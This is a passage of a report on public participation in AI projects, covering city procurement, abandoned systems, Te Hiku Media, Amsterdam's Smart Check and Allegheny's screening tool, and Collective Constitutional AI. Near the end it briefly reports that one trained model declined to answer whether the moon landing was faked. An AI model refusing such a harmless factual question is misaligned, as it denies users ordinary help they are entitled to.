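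In a formal purchase, the city publishes a request that describes what it needs, and vendors submit proposals. A committee of employees scores the proposals, the best vendors give demonstrations, and the city signs a contract with the winner. Residents could have the most influence before the request is published, when the welfare office decides whether to ask for software that finds overpayments, software that finds unpaid entitlements, or no software.

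By the time of the contract they have far less, and so does the city. The employees had to negotiate and sign before they could use the system, because the vendor kept it behind a paywall. Several regretted the terms when harms emerged after deployment, but cities often did not renegotiate. One city struggled to reach its vendor, then discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. This is a particularly severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the buyer has to commit before it can try the product.

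Many purchases bypass the formal process. In some cities, an employee can buy a cheap tool with a government payment card without having to tell anyone else. Cities also accept donated software and join contracts that other governments have negotiated, and vendors add AI features to programs that cities already use. Some city councils vote on every procurement contract, which gives the public a chance to object, but others do not. Price is a poor guide to which purchases warrant public discussion. One official described a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

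Even city staff who ask the right questions may get no answers. Vendors refused to describe their training data or report accuracy by demographic group, often saying the information was proprietary. One IT director rejected a product for this reason, which she could do because city policy required a review and gave her the authority to refuse. Elsewhere, reviewers had no such authority and purchases went ahead. Residents consulted through an office like that would be advising staff who can't stop a purchase.

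Johnson and colleagues spoke to no residents or vendors, and their sample leans towards large cities. Smaller cities probably have less expertise and bargaining power. Three of the seven cities had already set up separate AI reviews, which can catch free and low-cost tools. IT staff carried out these reviews internally, but the reviews are an obvious point at which to involve the public.

*Making the case for public participation in AI procurement* (Davies, 2025) compares AI to infrastructure such as roads. The essay appeared on the website of Connected by Data, an organisation that offers help with public engagement. A city that buys an AI system without planning for changes or an exit may be locked in. When social workers keep their own case notes, for example, they can agree on a new way of working with families and managers. Once software organises the work, it may be possible to change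 it only if managers negotiate through the contract. Davies therefore thinks early public involvement matters most where a system promises large benefits but will be hard to adapt. For familiar technologies, occasional public oversight might be enough.

Davies doesn't compare purchases that involved the public with purchases that did not, so the essay offers a reason to expect a benefit rather than evidence of one. But the reason fits what the city employees described. It also suggests that early consultation could be useful even if residents cannot redesign the product. Before the city signs, a panel of applicants could insist on a one-year contract, a right to suspend the model and access to its error rates, all of which would be much harder to obtain afterward.

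### Asking people about the purpose of a tool

If organisations asked people sooner, they would hear different things. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, tested a crime-mapping tool on 60 people from the Milwaukee area in 2019: 39 community members, 14 people with technical training and seven law enforcement officers. The researchers had built the tool from public records of robberies, thefts and vehicle thefts.

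The tool turns each recorded crime into a smooth mound centred on the place where it happened, then adds the mounds together, so areas where crimes cluster appear as hotspots. The user can set the width of the mounds, and widening them merges many small hotspots into a few large ones. Participants estimated the number of hotspots on three maps and placed five circles to show where they would send patrol cars. The researchers then interviewed them.

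Many of the community members questioned the purpose of such maps. One suspected that police would go "where they can make the most money" from fines. Others asked whether more police made a neighbourhood safer, or doubted the police reports behind the data because they had seen bystanders' videos that contradicted such reports. A technical participant described a feedback loop in which extra officers record extra offences, and police then use the map to send even more officers to the same place. A usability test of the map would have given participants no opportunity to raise most of these objections.

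Several of them, however, thought that crime maps would help them choose a home or a school, and one was willing to contribute personal data. A police department that consulted these people at goal-setting might have ended up with a different project, such as a public map, rather than a refusal.

The officers asked for practical improvements, including district boundaries and links between different types of crime. None of them changed the tool's settings, and they tended to accept the first map they saw. Community members and technical participants were more willing to experiment, and some learned how much the hotspots depended on the settings. A department that tested the tool only with its own officers might never have noticed this.

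The study comes close to showing what people say before a system exists, but police forces already used similar tools, and the participants had a working imitation in front of them. The imitation probably helped, as advocates of simulations would expect. The participants were also young (49 of the 60 were 30 or under), and no police department had promised to act on their answers. The results therefore show that people without technical training can raise basic questions about a tool's purpose, but not that asking them would have changed what the police used.

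Haque and colleagues also describe earlier workshops about models that predict risk in child welfare cases. Social workers and parents whom agencies had investigated both had serious concerns about the models. Both groups wanted to work on the problems that had led agencies to consider the models.

### Which abandoned projects leave a record

Some AI projects end after people object. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, for words suggesting that an organisation had responded by stopping, such as "suspension" and "scrapped". Of the 143 entries that matched, they kept 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system.

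Seventy-seven of the 91 systems, or 85%, ended after deployment. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. Stakeholder feedback contributed to the ending in about half the cases (Chappidi and Singh give 48 in their text and 45 in a table). Much of this feedback was unsolicited pressure, such as anger on social media, criticism from civil rights groups and investigations by journalists.

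Incident databases are weak evidence that objecting after deployment works better than objecting early, because a system usually has to reach the public before it can cause an incident that anyone reports. If a welfare office drops a proposal after a difficult meeting with applicants, the minutes may be the only record.

Suppose objections stop 100 projects at the proposal stage and 50 after deployment. If the database records 4% of the early cases and 90% of the late ones, it will contain 4 early cases and 45 late ones. Late cases will then make up 92% of the record, even though early objections stopped twice as many projects. Even a complete list of abandoned systems would not show whether early or late objections work better, because it would leave out every objection that failed. Researchers would need to know how many projects people opposed at each stage and how many of those stopped.

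Chappidi and Singh tried to fill the gap by surveying practitioners. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects. Six had ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, and only one had ended at deployment. Technical and data problems contributed to 11 of the 12 abandonments, stakeholder feedback to six, and ethical concerns to three. One team wanted to identify fishing operations at high risk of labour abuses, but gave up while defining the task because it could not measure its target variable reliably.

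Twelve projects, recruited through professional networks, are far too few to give a reliable share for any stage. "Stakeholders" could also mean colleagues or customers. The survey is still a useful check on the database, because it shows that teams do drop projects early and that the public seldom hears about it. Respondents described five other projects that went ahead although they thought their organisations should have stopped. In one, a client insisted on using AI to extract details from leases despite a warning that it might invent them. Most respondents said their organisations had no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

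*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) followed 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place, most of them after deployment. The researchers chose cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct events, so their numbers have the same bias as the database. The case histories are more informative than the totals because they show why so many objections come late.

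The people affected often did not know that an AI system was being used. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Consumer products, whose users could see they were dealing with an algorithm, were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people.

Once a system was running, stopping it could be slow and expensive. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. Ending its use took three years, press coverage and a court case. In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers for people who had lost benefits worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. Systems that other services depended on were especially hard to remove. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for benefits, officials had to rush to find another way to do the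 assessments, for example by training human assessors.

Early notice gave critics a better chance of stopping a system. Missouri published its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then filled in the proposed assessment for 1,200 patients to estimate how it would affect them. Johnson and colleagues report that when organisations announced their plans before deployment, they sometimes dropped a system before it could harm anyone. In another of the 40 cases, Brooklyn tenants defeated their landlord's facial recognition. Neither the tenants nor Missouri's patients had helped to set the goal, but they found out in time to contest it. Early notice is a smaller benefit than early participation, but a law can guarantee it much more easily.

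A system can also return after a successful campaign. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Public records showed that it had contracts with dozens of other cities, many previously undisclosed. Another firm later acquired some of its technology. The study counts PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer gave it up. Chappidi and Singh came across many systems that organisations had dropped and then reinstated, and left these out. Malta, for instance, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

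Even when a system stays off, its past decisions usually stand. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation did not review them, so rejected job applicants stayed rejected. One exception was in Britain, where an algorithm graded school-leavers who could not sit their exams. After protests, the exam boards replaced all of those grades with teachers' assessments.

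## Three projects compared: Māori speech recognition, Amsterdam welfare checks and Allegheny child welfare screening

Databases of abandoned systems record how projects ended, but rarely whom the organisers asked at the start. Three projects are documented well enough to follow from their first aim to the present. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand built speech recognition for its own language. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and carried on after a council representing welfare recipients asked it to stop. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted a tool that scores reports of child neglect, and still uses it ten years later.

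### Te Hiku Media sets its own goal

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitāia, near the northern tip of New Zealand. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) describes the broadcaster's mission as nurturing and spreading te reo Māori, the Māori language, as people in its district speak it. Speech recognition, which turns speech into text, came later and served that mission.

- June 1990: The New Zealand Māori Council lodges a legal claim to a Māori interest in radio frequencies. Mahelona credits a later claim, over the 4G spectrum, with funding the station's speech research.
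- From the early 1990s: The station builds up an archive of Māori speakers, which eventually holds about 1,000 hours.
- 2018: Te Hiku asks the public to read Māori phrases aloud for a speech model.
- December 2024: Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that the model is 92% accurate.
- November 2025: Te Hiku is working on Papa Reo, a seven-year, government-funded project to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools of their own, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.
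- May 2026: *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the same accuracy for Māori, and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku has released the model under its own licence.

The station wanted to transcribe its archive, so it started by recording elders. Staff explained the project to them, won their support and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku says that the elders' speech was the kind of content the station wanted to transcribe. A company building a voice assistant would have had less reason to start with elders.

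The elders could not supply enough speech, so Te Hiku turned to children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up, and they read over 200,000 phrases. Te Hiku had promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people. The response suggests that people trusted this promise, although nobody ran the same appeal without the promise for comparison.

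The promise became the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their data, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, and the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku also runs a transcription service with its own version of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*. Under that version, people who submit recordings remain guardians of those recordings and decide, according to Māori custom, whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

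For the same reason, Te Hiku refused companies that wanted its recordings, including Lionbridge, an American language-services firm that offered to pay for Māori speech. A sale would have let the buyer decide what to build and what to charge Māori speakers for it.

Te Hiku has accepted a lot of outside help on its own terms. It takes government money and uses NVIDIA's software. RNZ, the national public broadcaster, agreed to share old radio recordings for the language tools. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships.

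Setting the goal did not give Te Hiku control over the whole language, because a licence binds only people who get their data from the licensor. OpenAI trained Whisper, a multilingual speech model, on recordings from the internet that included Māori speech. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku calls Whisper a case study in colonisation and links to its critical evaluation of the model.

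One broadcaster cannot speak for all Māori. A Māori commentator told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is a European idea, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people. University developers of a separate Māori voice model faced this question when deciding who should look after it. They opened discussions with the three tribes of the woman whose voice they had used, rather than releasing the model publicly.

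Most accounts of Te Hiku come from the organisation itself, its partners or sympathetic journalists. They establish that it built an accurate model and kept control of it, but they do not measure whether more people speak Māori as a result, the outcome Te Hiku cares about.

### Smart Check and the council that said no

Amsterdam's project began inside the city government. Caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city started designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the initial screening of applications.

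The best account of what followed is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | City staff begin designing Smart Check |
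| Autumn 2021 | Staff present the plan to the Participation Council |
| March 2022 | The Participation Council asks the city to stop |
| May 2022 | The first bias test finds that the model wrongly flags migrants and men more often |
| March 2023 | Elected city councillors learn of the project |
| Spring and summer 2023 | The city tries the model on live applications |
| November 2023 | The alderman for social affairs stops the pilot |
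| January 2024 | The city abolishes the Participation Council |
| January 2025 | The city creates a new advisory council |

Smart Check had a better goal than many fraud models. In *Researchworthiness*, the machine-translated entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam said it wanted to prevent wrongful payments and also to spare honest applicants needless investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

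The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan about two years after design began. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After three meetings, the city had cut the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age, but the model would still select people for investigation.

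In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered scoring every applicant disproportionate because it would put very many people under suspicion to find a few. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications that later went through the pilot would have been fraudulent. The model also screened for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

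The city continued with the project after three other advisers approved it: the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the bias tests measured

Amsterdam's model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, gave each applicant a score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* breaks down the first model's results by nationality.

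| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures but against Dutch citizens on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

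The measures give conflicting results because staff judged different shares of the two groups' applications worth investigating. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share that needed no investigation, about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. When those shares differ, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot equalise every measure between the groups at once.

The city chose the second row. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal share of them. Applicants could have helped make that choice, but the Participation Council had withdrawn by the time the first results arrived in May 2022.

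Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. For cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly closed, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged.

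The team had also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The pilot's results

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register entry, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Both describe a trial on real applications, in which a flag could have consequences for the applicant.

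The model did worse than in testing. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found problems, but the number of investigations rose and the share stayed about the same. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

Part of the failure was that the model flagged too many people, which had a simple cause. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, and a model trained on such data tends to flag too many. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved that problem, but the new bias was harder to explain.

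The comparison with caseworkers is also less solid than it appears. The joint investigation describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the old selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers comes from comparing it with earlier results.

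### Did the objection or the pilot end it?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing after the pilot showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

The dates suggest that the city stopped because of the pilot rather than the Participation Council's letter. It carried on for about 20 months after the letter and stopped within months of the pilot's results. The city's leaders had not rejected the use of algorithms in such decisions either. In October 2023 the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite the letter.

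Bad results alone, however, might not have ended the project. The project team wanted about another 12 months to improve the model, and might have got them if the project had faced no critics. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. The Netherlands had recently had a scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud. The Participation Council was one critic among several, and the published accounts do not show how much its letter influenced Groot Wassink.

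The Participation Council's main objection was that scoring every applicant was out of proportion to the amount of fraud. The pilot did not test this, because it measured bias and accuracy, and a model could pass on both even if scoring everyone was disproportionate. The council had also feared discrimination, and the model did discriminate. In the pilot, however, women and Dutch citizens were at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, rather than migrants.

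If the city had stopped in March 2022, it would have saved some of the roughly €535,000 it spent and spared applicants a faulty trial. It might also never have learned how biased its own caseworkers were. The city has since gone back to relying on those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the choice to stop the project "a bit like no decision". By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

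Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the need to report every change in circumstances. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why it did not look for people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied, an option the invented welfare office also had. A pilot of Smart Check could not have led the city to any of these alternatives.

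City councillors had even less influence over Smart Check's aim than the recipients did. They learned of the project in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that staff were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. The argument that an elected council has already set the goal does not apply to a project like this.

### What became of the Participation Council

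About two weeks after the pilot ended, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) gives as the reason an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the closeness of the dates is not evidence of retaliation.

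A year later, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor council. The new council may advise on plans and projects from the preparation stage, which is better than learning about them two years in. It has six weeks to respond to a request, and the city must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, but the council cannot stop a project. Former members of the old council may not join, which the city says gives other people a turn.

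At first, all the council's seats were for recipients and their organisations. In October 2025, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot wijziging* (2025) opened the council to former recipients, professionals and volunteers with relevant experience. The city now aims to fill at least six of up to twelve seats with recipients or their representatives.

Smart Check is still not in use in 2026. Harry Bodaar, an Amsterdam welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Yet the register entry, which the city last edited in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better selection among the model's advantages. Residents who relied on the register would not learn that the pilot's results contradicted this.

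### Allegheny County chooses prediction first

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of calls a year about possible child neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate each report or screen it out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score calculated from hundreds of pieces of government data about the people involved, and they can override it. Reports of physical and sexual abuse go through a separate process that does not use the score.

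- 2014: The county seeks proposals for using its data in predictive risk modelling, and chooses a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology.
- 2015: It seeks independent evaluators, before the tool is in use.
- August 2016: Call screeners start using the tool.
- January 2018: A consulting firm publishes an evaluation of how the county introduced it.
- December 2018: Version 2 replaces the first model.
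- April 2019: The county publishes an impact evaluation by researchers at Stanford University.
- May 2024: The county publishes its own review of the evidence.
- 2026: The county describes the tool on its website as still in use.

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes the first two years as an exploration of how to make better use of existing data, but the request for proposals had already specified predictive modelling. The public meetings came afterwards, so residents could discuss where and how to use a prediction. Smaller caseloads and more help for families were outside the project.

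It is hard to find anything that the meetings changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists community engagement among the steps before the launch but names no change that came from it. The page attributes version 2 to an evaluation and to the county's own commitment to improving the tool. Residents may have influenced details that the page leaves out, but they did not persuade the county to pursue a different aim.

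The county has also described the score in different ways. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) said in its review that the tool estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will remove the child from home within two years. On an older web page, the department called the score a prediction of future involvement in child welfare. On the current page, it describes the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

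Removal from home is an imperfect measure of harm to a child. Harm can go unseen by any judge, and a judge can remove a child who would have been safe at home with better support. The Allegheny tool predicts removal because the records contain removals, just as the hospital algorithm used cost as a proxy for need.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses the objection that the tool just predicts the child welfare system's own decisions. The researchers compared scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were more likely to have been treated for injuries. This supports the county's view that the score captures some real danger, but it doesn't show that an investigation is the best response.

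### What families and workers asked for

Two sets of workshops show how much people's answers depend on what they are asked. Neither represents Allegheny County's residents, but both dealt with this kind of tool.

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues spoke to 83 people in workshops, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to a summary of the same title by Toi Āria, the New Zealand design group that helped run them. Two of the researchers, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had also worked on Allegheny's tool. The team was working with a child welfare agency and asked participants about specific design choices.

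*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants were uncomfortable with algorithms, largely because they already distrusted the agencies that would use them. In one scenario, an agency offered support to a young mother. Participants approved of offers such as home visits, but they took it as a threat when the agency said that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child. They also opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

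Brown and colleagues recommended more transparency and better communication. That might make an offer of help less frightening, but clearer explanations will not remove any good reasons people have for distrusting an agency.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one said they trusted agencies to make unbiased decisions.

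A county could have granted some of their requests and kept its tool. Others would have needed another project.

| What participants suggested | Could a county do it and keep the same goal? |
|---|---|
| Test for racial bias before deployment and regularly afterwards | Yes |
| Leave out postcodes and demographic data | Yes, possibly with less accurate predictions |
| Add data on caseworkers and on the help a family received | Yes, if the records are good enough |
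| Give families more control over decisions about technology | Yes, though families might then choose another goal |
| Use predictions to offer childcare, housing or money instead of investigations | No, the model would have to predict who needs help |
| Tell teachers and others who must report neglect when a report is unnecessary | No, the tool would advise different people and aim for fewer reports |
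| Use the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes | No, the agency would become the subject |
| Reduce caseloads, or give the money directly to families | No, and neither requires AI |

The suggestion was to use the county's data to evaluate agencies instead of families. A former foster child who now ran a private agency argued that six open cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help six times. "It's measuring the system," she said. A risk model may treat the same six cases as a warning about the parents. Someone who raised this in 2014 could have proposed another use for the data, but by 2022 the county had been scoring families for six years.

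Participants disagreed. Some thought a predictive tool could reduce individual caseworkers' biases while larger reforms were under way. Many liked using predictions to offer help, but others feared that any contact with an agency would expose families to more reports. Allegheny County can pursue a more supportive goal, since it has a separate tool for preventive services, Hello Baby. But for the participants who feared agency contact, a new goal would not be enough while the same agency was in charge.

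Stapleton and colleagues also excluded children and recruited few former foster youth, a serious gap because the tool is meant to protect children. Parents who have been investigated know a great deal about needless investigations but can say less about a child whose case a call screener wrongly closed. Many participants came through a parents' organisation or the researchers' contacts, and most lived in New York or California.

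The two studies also show a trade-off in who organises participation. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency, which gave them a better chance of influencing a real tool, but they asked about narrower choices. Stapleton and colleagues could ask anything because they were independent, though they acknowledged that agencies had no reason to listen to them. Alexandra Chouldechova worked on both studies, so the questions did not differ simply because the research groups were unconnected.

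### The county's defence

In NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*, Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, defends the tool by arguing that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". No call screener could read hundreds of records during a call. Two outside ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the earlier methods.

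*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared the county's decisions before and after August 2016. Accuracy improved for children whom staff screened in and fell slightly for those they screened out. The tool did not raise the overall rate of investigations. The gap between Black and White children in how often investigations led to an open case narrowed, but individual screeners did not become more consistent.

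This is better evidence than Amsterdam had for its pilot, and much better than most public agencies collect. But Allegheny County did not randomly assign calls to screeners with and without the tool, so other changes at the time could have affected the results. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the design as less robust than a randomised trial.

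Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what agencies and reporters do. If caseworkers are too quick to open cases against poor families, a tool that sends them more poor families could appear accurate.

Allegheny County does not accept that criticism of its tool reflects the tool's effects. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the county's Department of Human Services, contrasts what people believe such models do with what studies find. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critique of the tool published by the American Civil Liberties Union, counters that the choices built into a model are political as well as technical.

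Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare the tool with different alternatives. Dalton compares it with the same call screeners deciding without a score, and the evaluation gives her some support. Stapleton's participants compared it with smaller caseloads, fewer reports and money for families. Nobody has evaluated the tool against those alternatives, because the county started with prediction. A better evaluation of the existing tool could not show which project the county should have chosen.

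### Timing, power and outcome

| | Te Hiku Media | Smart Check | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| When affected people had a say | From the start | About two years into design | After the county had chosen prediction |
| Their power | Control of the goal, data and licence | Advice | Advice |
| What they changed | The whole project reflects their aim | Some inputs, but not the aim | No specific change on the county's current page |
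| Position in 2026 | In use under its own licence | Out of use | In use |

The cases fit the claim that people can change less once an organisation has chosen its goal. In Amsterdam and Allegheny, officials listened to comments on the design but kept the aim. However, the table cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of power, because the only people who helped set the goal also controlled the project. If Amsterdam had presented its idea to the Participation Council in 2019, the council could still only have advised against it. If the council had held a veto in 2022, it could have stopped Smart Check before the pilot, even though staff had worked on it for years.

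Amsterdam's project shows that consulting people before deployment does not guarantee that an organisation will reconsider its aim. It also shows that a government can give up a system after spending years and half a million euros on it. The pilot in effect gave the city a point at which to decide whether to continue, but the city had set no such point for deciding whether to select applicants by algorithm in the first place.

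Three cases cannot show how often early participation works, or how much difference it makes. These three are well known partly because they make good stories, while an ordinary project that residents improved in a workshop would get little attention. They also differ in ways that matter more than timing. The people who recorded their voices for Te Hiku volunteered, unlike people under welfare investigation, and a transcription error does far less harm than wrongly removing a child from their family. A speech model for a language its makers want to save was always likely to meet less resistance than the other two projects.

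Even the outcomes are hard to rank. Te Hiku's speech recognition model is accurate, but nobody has measured its effect on the Māori language. Amsterdam's critics got the result they wanted, but were left with a selection process they also considered discriminatory. Allegheny's tool has been in use for a decade, which could mean that it works or that it has become difficult to remove.

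## Public input into general-purpose AI models

Amsterdam's staff knew from the start whom Smart Check would score, but a company planning a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, knows much less about whom its model will affect. Customers may use the model to write essays, summarise medical notes or pick out welfare applications for investigation. At the goal-setting stage nobody can list these uses, so nobody can say who will be affected or what might harm them. This is a severe case of Collingridge's dilemma, because other companies have built products on the model by the time its uses become clear.

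Developers have still asked the public for input. In the three best-documented trials, which took place between 2023 and 2025, they asked how a model should answer its users.

### How developers shape a chatbot

In pre-training, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the internet. The result is a base model, or foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Post-training then teaches the model how to behave towards users. In the most common method, paid raters compare possible answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones the raters preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* explains that models learn this behaviour from data, so companies do not program it line by line.

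A written specification sets out how a company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In the 2023 trial, developers used the constitution directly in training. A model compared pairs of answers against the constitution's principles, and developers used those comparisons in place of some human ratings. The Model Spec is mainly for human readers, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and the company's models do not yet fully follow it.

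The trials involved the public in post-training and in writing the specification. Pre-training also depends on the public, since millions of people wrote the text it uses, but supplying text gives them no say in the model.

### A constitution from a public vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on rules that other people had proposed, and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

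A simple count of votes would have let a large bloc overrule a smaller one. The researchers therefore used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a rule, it would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the cut-off of 0.723. A rule supported by everyone in one group and half the other would score 0.5. The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

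They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which makes this the cleanest comparison among the studies of participation described so far. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It scored about the same as the model with Anthropic's constitution on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution had a barely significant advantage on harmlessness, equivalent to raters choosing it about 53% of the time.

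Public input therefore did little or no damage to performance, but how closely the model followed the public's wishes is less clear. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the other declined to answer. That fits the public's preference for objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as being the most helpful and being the least dangerous.

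The procedure favoured rules that few people objected to. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as more democratic than leaving the choice to developers, but still a kind of majority rule over those who disagree. Scoring by group weakens this criticism but doesn't remove it, because a rule with 86% support in each group would pass regardless of how it affected the other 14%.

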